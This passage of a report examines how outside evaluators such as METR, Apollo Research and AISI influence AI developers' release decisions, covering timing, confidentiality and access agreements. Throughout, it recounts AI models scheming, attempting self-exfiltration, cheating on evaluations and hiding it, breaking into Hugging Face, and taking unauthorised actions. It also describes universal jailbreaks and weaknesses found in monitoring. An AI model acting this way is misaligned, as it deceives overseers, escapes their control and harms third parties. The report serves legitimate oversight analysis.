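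Anthropic also considered future models in its determination, as the policy allows, whereas METR assessed whether the July models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic could therefore declare the threshold met without accepting METR's conclusion about the July models.

A good reason to let expectations count is that a company that waited for benchmark scores would always decide late. In the filing, Anthropic described much of its evidence as "derived from lagging indicators". Zinner explains that by the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is already over.

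But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than past results. METR listed "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the evidence that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing. The filing doesn't identify those models or give the size or timing of the speed-up Anthropic expects. In November Anthropic reached the more cautious conclusion, so the lack of evidence did little harm. If Anthropic had used private forecasts to conclude that the threshold was not met, outsiders would have had just as little to examine.

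What follows from the determination is partly set out in the policy. Once this threshold is met, Anthropic plans to:

- complete ambitious research projects on security, aimed at protecting its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or by AI systems;
- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings and partly by testing whether its auditing methods can be fooled;
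- make its own search for jailbreaks more effective than the combined efforts of the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find flaws;
- report its progress on all of this in risk reports, subject to external review.

These projects are substantial, and none is a pause. Anthropic wrote in the November filing that further reports would follow. It gives more detail on its plans in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it says contains public goals rather than "hard commitments". If Anthropic misses a goal, it must discuss the failure in its next risk report.

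## What have developers done with other unwelcome findings?

METR questioned how Anthropic described its models but did not object to their release. Apollo Research went further in 2025 and advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4. In 2026, outsiders brought OpenAI several unwelcome findings about GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers fixed some of the problems before release, put off fixing others, and sometimes rejected the criticism.

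### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo to test a snapshot of Claude Opus 4, saved before training was complete, for deception and sabotage. Apollo reported that the snapshot used strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. In some tests, the snapshot tried to write self-propagating worms, forged legal documents, and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. But it schemed so often that Apollo wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

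Anthropic had already seen much the same behaviour and called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning". In its system card for the model, Anthropic traced most of the problem to a narrower fault, which was that the snapshot was too willing to obey harmful system prompts. System prompts are the standing instructions that a business or developer gives a model before the user types anything. Most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and none used an ordinary system prompt. That is a good reason to doubt that the model would scheme as often in normal use, but a weaker reason to dismiss the result, because a customer could write a prompt like Apollo's.

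In one of Anthropic's own tests, a system prompt told a Claude model to sell sham medical products through a medical advice app. Early snapshots of the model complied almost every time. Before release, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It did not think this was the sole cause, and it made several kinds of change to the model's training. The final model complied only about as often as earlier Claude models.

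A related problem was that the model would generally continue copying itself out of Anthropic's servers if it believed it had already begun. Anthropic added training against this only very late, so the behaviour was "still largely present in the final model". The company relied on its security to stop any real attempt.

Anthropic printed Apollo's advice in the system card, where outsiders could read it. But it had no results from Apollo's tests for the final model, so outsiders could not check whether that version would have passed. Based on similar scenarios in its own automated audit, Anthropic believed the model now behaved roughly like others on the market. A commenter on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it "a strange choice" not to bring Apollo back, but liked the system card overall and thought companies that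 admit no such risks were far worse.

The criticism is fair, because repeating the same tests would have been the most direct way to find out whether Apollo's objection still applied. Apollo had also advised against internal deployment, and Anthropic did not say in its published reply whether staff stopped using the snapshot.

### The Midas Project and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said OpenAI had released it without safeguards that its own framework required. A new California law made the accusation more serious, because it requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

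The dispute is over one row of a table in OpenAI's framework, which covers the High threshold for cybersecurity, the risks that come with it, and the safeguards OpenAI requires. Those safeguards include protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". The risks are that malicious users might carry out more cyberattacks and that a model might get round OpenAI's controls, such as its monitoring. According to the framework, the second risk arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

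The two sides read the row as follows:

- **The Midas Project:** The safeguards column says nothing about autonomy, so any model that is High in cybersecurity needs the misalignment protections.
- **OpenAI:** The protections are there to deal with the second danger, so a model needs them only if it also has long-range autonomy.

On the wording alone, the Midas Project has a better case than OpenAI. The framework deals with long-range autonomy in a separate table, where the potential response for a model with High capability in any tracked category is to require a report on misalignment safeguards. If that entry already covers models that are both High and autonomous, the requirement in the cybersecurity row adds little under OpenAI's reading. OpenAI's reading does fit the purpose of the rule, and the heading of the safeguards column, "risk-specific safeguard guidelines", gives it some support.

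In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on the day of release, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release, according to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, did not think the text was ambiguous.

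OpenAI's reading still required someone to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI concluded that it did not, based on stand-in tests and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, but admitted that it had no robust tests for this ability. The outside evidence was mixed. CAISI saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work, but the model solved none of the challenges when the security lab Irregular tested it on a benchmark of multi-stage attacks.

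OpenAI applied two standards of proof to GPT-5.3-Codex. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent because it did "not yet have evidence" of it. If OpenAI had applied the first standard to both, it would have had great difficulty justifying the release without the extra protections.

The complaint came too late to affect the release, and OpenAI denied breaking the law. The company monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a safeguards report for internal deployment. If the Midas Project's reading is right, that acknowledgment means OpenAI fell short.

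Anyone could compare the two readings with the published text. Outsiders had much less information for assessing the model's autonomy, because OpenAI based its conclusion partly on internal judgments.

No authority is known to have ruled on the dispute. In February, the California attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. In August it announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and in September it subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

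California sued OpenAI in November. According to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the state alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The announcement links these allegations to "cybersecurity incidents", so the case may never settle what the framework required in February.

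The July breach undermined OpenAI's argument for later models. The models that broke into Hugging Face reportedly worked on their own for days, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*, Nolan (2026) also reported that several outside experts thought the models had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI did not answer that question but said it was reviewing the incident with external advisers.

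### METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its general release in July 2026 but could not reliably measure its time horizon because the model kept cheating. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the rules of the task, and METR detected this more often than with any public model it had evaluated in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

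The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

METR (2026) did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. METR also noted that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected such incidents and shared them.

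OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach even the High threshold for self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. METR's stated conclusion did not address that threshold, so it gave only limited support to OpenAI's determination.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that METR found an unusually high rate of cheating and did not trust the measurement. It links to the full report but omits the three estimates and METR's remark about concealment. It explains the cheating fairly mildly, saying that OpenAI had trained the model to be more persistent and that this sometimes led it outside the rules. The card's account of METR's work mentions no resulting change to the model or its safeguards.

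AISI also saw cheating, in 12% of its cyber test samples, slightly less than with the previous model. On one impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on an external service and set off a security alert at AISI. Within weeks of METR's report, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. METR had not predicted anything on that scale, but the cheating had consequences beyond making one measurement less accurate.

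METR published its own report, so readers could compare it with OpenAI's summary. They still had to trust METR about the unpublished evidence, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on that evidence. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed the report's conclusions or tone, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

### AISI and the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks

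The clearest example of a fix before launch came from AISI's tests of GPT-5.6's safeguards. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, each of which can get past a model's restrictions on many different requests. It found some in the cyber domain in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them, apparently without making it less capable.

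OpenAI treated the jailbreaks as faults to repair between test rounds. By launch, it had worked to reproduce and mitigate each one AISI had reported. AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, but OpenAI released the model and committed to more testing.

OpenAI held that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that its safeguards should force an attacker to spend "considerable time and effort" finding them. AISI's speed seems inconsistent with that aim. But AISI could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the reasoning of the system that blocks harmful answers, and its decision on each attempt. A real attacker would have none of this information and would probably need longer.

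Outsiders could not check how well the repairs worked. For an attack that OpenAI had found itself, the system card says that further safeguards cut the success rate from 10% to zero. It gives no comparable figures for AISI's attacks.

### Jailbreaks that OpenAI left until later

Five months earlier, OpenAI had responded differently to similar findings about GPT-5.3-Codex. Expert testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the system that screens for dangerous cyber requests and submitted 21 jailbreaks. Six worked on all the test requests, and 14 worked on most. In a separate campaign, testers found 132 cases where the system failed to block something it should have.

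AISI found a universal jailbreak for the model in about ten hours of manual testing. The jailbreak worked on about 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests, with up to 200 attempts per request.

OpenAI decided that the expert testers' jailbreaks were "not blocking and will be remediated", meaning it could release the model before fixing them. It reasoned that other safeguards would remain in place and that the jailbreaks had taken the testers a lot of effort. The system card reports AISI's jailbreak but doesn't mention a fix before launch.

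This may have been reasonable, since account monitoring can catch a person who gets past one filter. But the hours testers spent are weak evidence that jailbreaks were hard to find, because OpenAI observed that the more skilled groups found them faster, and AISI needed only about ten hours. Readers could see how many jailbreaks the testers had found, but could not tell from the system card when, or whether, OpenAI had fixed them all.

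### How often did a finding change the outcome?

Developers made fixes before release after Apollo's advice and after AISI's tests of GPT-5.6. OpenAI postponed at least some of the repairs to GPT-5.3-Codex. Neither the Midas Project's complaint nor METR's evaluation led to any reported change before release.

| Outside finding | Change before release | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo on Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic changed the training | None |
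| The Midas Project on GPT-5.3-Codex | None; the complaint came after release | None |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | None reported | None |
| AISI on GPT-5.6 | OpenAI worked to mitigate the reported jailbreaks | None |
| Expert testers and AISI on GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI postponed repairs to the testers' jailbreaks | None |

Even the first row somewhat overstates Apollo's influence, because Anthropic had found the same problem itself and might have made the same changes anyway. Outside findings have also sometimes helped bring about stronger safeguards. For example, outside testers' impressions contributed to the doubts that led Anthropic to apply its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4.

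Five cases are too few to give a rate, but in these the developers were most willing to act on specific faults that their engineers could repair, because a repair did not require the company to change its formal conclusions. OpenAI did not change its position when the Midas Project said the company had misread its own rules. Anthropic also kept its view of the risk after METR criticized its evidence in reviews.

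None of these findings stopped a release. The known pauses at OpenAI in 2026 had other causes. In July, OpenAI said it had paused internal access to a model built to work autonomously for very long periods, after its own monitoring revealed unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. It restored access after strengthening the model and its safeguards. In August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The pause followed an incident in OpenAI's own cyber testing.

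OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a preview. It linked this limit to a government access process, which it did not want to become "the long-term default". The episode is evidence that a government can slow a release, but not that an evaluator's finding slowed this one.

### Findings that leave no record

These cases are public because a developer, an evaluator or a critic published something about them, so they are a poor sample of what happens in private. METR alone lists 12 reports on evaluations it carried out with developers, and a published report need not include every problem the two sides settled.

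Because some cases are missing from the public record, outside testing may look less or more influential than it is. An evaluator may privately raise a problem that the developer fixes, or that leads it to delay the launch, without the public ever hearing of it. Developers may also have ignored warnings that the evaluators could not publish.

Confidentiality terms make a cancelled release especially hard to detect. The approval rule in the contract excerpts from OpenAI covers the outputs of unreleased models and any work evaluators produce using them. If an evaluator persuaded OpenAI to abandon a model, the model would stay unreleased, so the finding behind that decision would generally stay confidential.

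## Does outside testing come too late to change the decision?

An outside finding can change a release only while the company still has a real choice. It can come too late if the company sets the launch date before the results arrive, if its staff are already using the model, or if the evaluator is reviewing a report that came out after the release.

### When the launch date comes first

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that the company's leaders had chosen the date first and that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before those tests began. The company denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch was stressful for its teams.

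Those tests were mainly internal, but outsiders faced the same pressure. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, and that some testers had less than a week with one of them, o3. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities had emerged only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process faster.

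Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators' time with a model ranged from none before release to more than 20 business days. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and Apollo Research and AISI had less than that with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

People can even disagree about what "before release" means. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an "experimental" model. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the promises it made in Seoul. Google answered that outside testers, including AISI, had examined the model, but according to TIME, AISI received it only after the March release. If an experimental version doesn't count as a release, a company can describe its tests as pre-release even though the public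 is already using the model.

Short tests are also weaker. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat tests that failed, so they often find only the obvious problems. If the company waits for evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, this shortage of time makes release more likely.

A late result also has to be worse to change the decision, because postponing a launch costs more as the date approaches. In the earlier invented example, needless safeguards cost $50 million and a missed crossing costs $950 million, so the company should act once the probability of a crossing exceeds 5%. If a last-minute postponement raised the cost of acting needlessly to $450 million, the company would act only when the probability exceeded 450/(450 + 950), or about 32%. The same finding could therefore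 justify a delay in the first month of testing but not in the last week.

Developers can delay a launch, however. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed a model release, citing a safety review, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The company released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical capability. Even with the delay, an outside evaluator given the model on the day of that announcement would have had 18 full working days before the launch, slightly fewer than the European code recommends.

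### When staff are already using the model

A test before public release can come after a long period of internal deployment. In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing at release suits products such as cars, where the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue unintended aims, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. METR still thought tests before release were probably necessary, but it wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

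Some models are never released. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used both models "heavily" and Anthropic did not intend to release Model 2. The Next Web reported that Model 2 had not been through the company's full set of pre-release tests. An outside evaluator who relied on the usual invitation before a launch would never have been invited to test it.

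Anthropic's policy partly covers this gap. The company must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed publicly. But staff may have been using the model for a while before the company makes that determination, and the analysis need not involve an outsider.

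Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) extends METR's argument. Apollo points out that many risks depend on how a company monitors and controls a model during development, and that evaluators cannot learn this by testing the final version. Its main example is the July break-in at Hugging Face, which Apollo thinks such testing could not have caught. This is slightly overstated, because METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, had already revealed frequent cheating. But the other model was unreleased, so a test tied to its launch would have come too late.

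Problems during development can also stay hidden for months. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company discovered the incident only in August, six months after publishing its verdict on the finished model. It found the transcripts while gathering material to share with METR. Working with an outside evaluator therefore helped uncover the incident, but too late to affect the launch.

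### When the review follows the report

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August covering its models as of 15 July. METR's reviews of two sections followed on 20 October and 5 November.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that rate, the time horizon of the best models would grow by a factor of 2^(d/110) over a delay of d days.

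| Event | Date | Days after coverage ended | Growth in time horizon at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage ends | 15 July | 0 | None |
| Anthropic publishes the report | 14 August | 30 | 1.2 times |
| METR reviews the misalignment section | 20 October | 97 | 1.8 times |
| METR reviews the automated research section | 5 November | 113 | 2.0 times |

On this trend, the best models could handle tasks twice as long by the time of the second review. That is only a rough guide, because models improve in jumps and a doubled time horizon does not mean twice the danger. METR's conclusions still held for the models it had reviewed, since those models had not changed, but readers could learn little from them about what Anthropic was building by then. Four days after the second review, Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.2.

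The delay was even longer when measured from the release decision. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to vetted partners on 9 June, 133 days before the first review and 149 days before the second.

Anthropic introduced the gap between the end of a report's coverage and its publication in July 2026, so that staff would not have to add recent changes at short notice. The policy allows up to 30 days, and Anthropic used all 30 for its August report. Mowshowitz thought a month now seemed "like quite a while". If the board received a report on the day of publication and everyone kept to the policy's timetable for external review, the review would appear no more than 67 days (30 + 7 + 30) after coverage ended. METR's voluntary reviews took 30 and 46 days longer.

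The spring review had a similar problem. On 8 May, METR published its assessment of the February report's section on automated research. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

Outside reviewers can improve a risk report by assessing it in draft. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR assessed drafts of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and both organisations revised their documents as a result. But this was in October, too late to affect Anthropic's release of Opus 4 in May.

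Working inside the company shortened the delay much more. METR's staff left Anthropic on 29 October and seven days later, on 5 November, published their assessment of how fast research was accelerating there. That assessment was nearly current, although the verdict on Anthropic's models that readers received the same day covered those of mid-July. Anthropic may have learned METR's views earlier, since METR's staff had arrived two days before the August report came out. The 97 and 113 days measure how long the public waited, which matters less for the company's decisions than when its executives heard the findings.

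### What a late finding can still change

A finding that comes too late for one launch can still affect the company's view of the risk. AISI tested Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity challenge in late July, weeks after the model's release and after the period covered by the risk report. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, ai.rud.is reports, an AI agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used a second account to approve its own change.

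AISI published its findings on 4 August, ten days before the risk report. They were the main reason Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating in that report, although it thought its own arguments probably still supported the lower rating. An outside test changed an official conclusion within about three weeks, but the new rating did not restrict a model that partners had been using since June.

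Findings can also improve the safeguards around models in internal use, even if they don't arrive before a launch. In February and March, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its models and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

A staged release gives the company more time to act on test results. Anthropic gave its Mythos models to selected partners and held back general release until the safeguards for Fable 5 were ready. During a limited release, a bad result can still keep a model from the wider public. Staging works best against harm caused by outside users, because the company can cut off their access. METR points out that the risk of theft lasts for as long as the company has the trained model, so a finding that the model is too dangerous to keep in poorly protected storage is already late if it comes after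 training ends.

Giving evaluators more time also has drawbacks, because the company's staff have to supervise longer tests and the launch may have to wait. Charnock and colleagues add that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the company releases a different version from the one the evaluators tested. Apollo had this problem when it tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, though starting early also gave Anthropic time to change the training. A long early test followed by a short repeat on the final version would delay the launch less than a long test at the end.

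*We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (Apollo, 2026) proposes another way to save time. Outsiders would work while the developer was still training the model, so the launch would not have to wait for them. At the simplest level, they would test versions saved partway through training. With more access, they would inspect the training data and review a log of the problems the developer noticed and how it responded. Apollo worries that signs of scheming might appear midway and then disappear from view, either because the model learns to hide them or because the developer trains away the visible symptoms. Apollo thinks this is likely but is very uncertain. It has an interest in the proposal because it intends to carry out such assessments itself.

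Apollo's new work at OpenAI is a step in that direction. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the arrangement, in which six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company, looking at training, evaluations and internal deployment. By comparison, Apollo had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

METR now prefers periodic assessments of a whole company to tests at the point of release. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks. Such assessments can cover models that will never be released, but they also involve delays. METR published this one on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment period ended. And when an assessment isn't tied to a launch, there is no fixed point at which anyone must consider the findings before going ahead.

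### How to tell whether a result came in time

Giving an evaluator a model before launch is only weak evidence that the results could have changed the decision. To judge that, outsiders would need to know when the evaluator received the model, which version it was, when the results reached the decision-makers, and whether the company had already committed to a launch date through contracts or announcements. A gap of several weeks between the results and the final decision would be encouraging, though the company might use that time only to prepare its launch.

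A company would give better evidence by stating in writing, before the tests, which results would postpone the release. If Anthropic had announced what rate of scheming in Apollo's tests would delay Claude Opus 4, and Apollo had repeated those tests on the final version, readers could have checked whether the launch depended on the results. The most convincing evidence would be a company postponing a launch because of an outside result, as OpenAI paused work on Astra because of an internal one.

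## What power do evaluators have without a veto?

An evaluator who thinks a company is about to release a dangerous model cannot delay the release, but can publish a disagreement, tell readers what the company withheld, take the matter to the board, or stop working with the company. How much these steps can achieve depends largely on the evaluator's agreement with the company. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let evaluators work inside the company, on quite different terms.

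### The promises of September 2026

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei sees this as the key to verifying any promise to slow AI development, and commits Anthropic to it immediately. The quoted passage offers evaluators broad access but doesn't give them any say over what the company releases.

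Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded with a similar pledge on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman also used the phrase "employee-like access".

Both companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories "pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". A company could meet this minimal commitment with an evaluator it picked itself, on terms it drafted, and then ignore the results. OpenAI presented its November agreements as a way of meeting its commitments under the Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. But OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge, which is harder to meet.

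### Comparing the agreements

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). They can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as the company's own risk assessment team (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

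OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November, each covering a particular task. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models subvert human control during training, testing or internal use. Transluce is reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch problems such as deception and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure that scores it. The table compares these two pilots with METR's arrangement at Anthropic. Its last column draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

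| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| Company's power over the report | Can require narrow redactions | Can request redactions of confidential information | Can request redactions; bars results on internal-only models |
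| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether redactions affected a finding | How redactions and refused confirmations affected a finding | Which access requests OpenAI refused, and the effect |
| Evaluator's power to delay a release | None known | None known | None listed |
| Company's duty to answer a finding | None known | None known | None listed |

METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. In an earlier three-week exercise, listed in METR's *Updates*, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, found several new weaknesses in that monitoring.

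Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may be useful to OpenAI, but hiring a specialist to help debug its training does not subject the company to an outside check.

The last two rows of the table matter most for authority. No known clause in any of these agreements lets an evaluator delay a release or obliges the company to answer a finding. OpenAI, however, can ask the evaluators to delay their reports. This is sensible because a report might describe a weakness that attackers could use before the company repairs it.

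### Who controls the evaluators' work?

OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Any company would want to vet people who will handle its unreleased models. But OpenAI could also use this power to keep out someone it finds difficult, and the public would have trouble telling why that person was rejected. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

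Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusal affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to agree to reasonable requests. Publishing works less well when evaluators don't know what to ask for, which is likely when they are seeing a company's internal tests and records for the first time.

Payment gives OpenAI limited influence over these evaluators. Transluce is taking no money for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. METR doesn't accept payment for evaluations either. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered payment to all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. Paying regardless of results removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but a paid evaluator still has a reason to please it if it wants another contract.

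Critics have objected more to the level of access. NPR reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what Altman promised, and Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of evaluators. Transluce, one of the participants, effectively confirms this by saying that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research argued on 29 September, in its case for embedded evaluators, that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later it accepted a pilot with what it calls "scoped rules of access", which does not meet its own standard.

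Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replied that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. It is too early to say whether the pilots will lead to what Altman promised or replace it.

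The AI Evaluator Forum publishes a general standard for evaluators' minimum operating conditions, called AEF-1. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot in the final report. This should make it easier to compare evaluations and to notice when a company's terms get worse. It doesn't improve the terms, because the agreement Transluce describes includes no promise that OpenAI will meet the standard.

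### Can employees speak freely to evaluators?

Employees know which tests the company skipped and which results worried the people who ran them. An evaluator who only reads documents may never think to ask about these things. Employees "help you find your blind spots," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR. By Von Arx's reading, only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

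Apollo can talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to other people, but this doesn't help a worried employee who wants to speak without the company knowing.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it without further support. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, it must either establish the point independently or get OpenAI to confirm it in a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule has some merit because employees can be wrong, but it works badly for disagreements inside the company. METR could report that one Anthropic researcher thought hiring, rather than AI, was probably the biggest cause of the company's faster progress. Apollo would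 need OpenAI's confirmation to publish a similar remark from an OpenAI employee, unless it could establish the point independently.

These rules came a few weeks after a dispute about the same kind of contact. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

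The three researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to brief an evaluator can still break a rule about what to send or how. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policy said about it. Whoever is right, other employees who have read Korbak's account have a reason to tell METR less than the rules permit.

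Clear written rules might help, because people would know what they can safely say. The November pilots have written rules, but these also ensure that OpenAI knows who is talking. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

### Publishing a disagreement

Publishing a report has an effect when its readers can put pressure on the company over its decision. Customers can leave, investors can ask questions, and legislators can write new rules. NPR reports that METR's November assessment of Anthropic raised concern about how close the leading companies are to automating AI research, and that some people in the field are calling for regulation. Since METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was low, the report mattered more to the political debate than to any one release.

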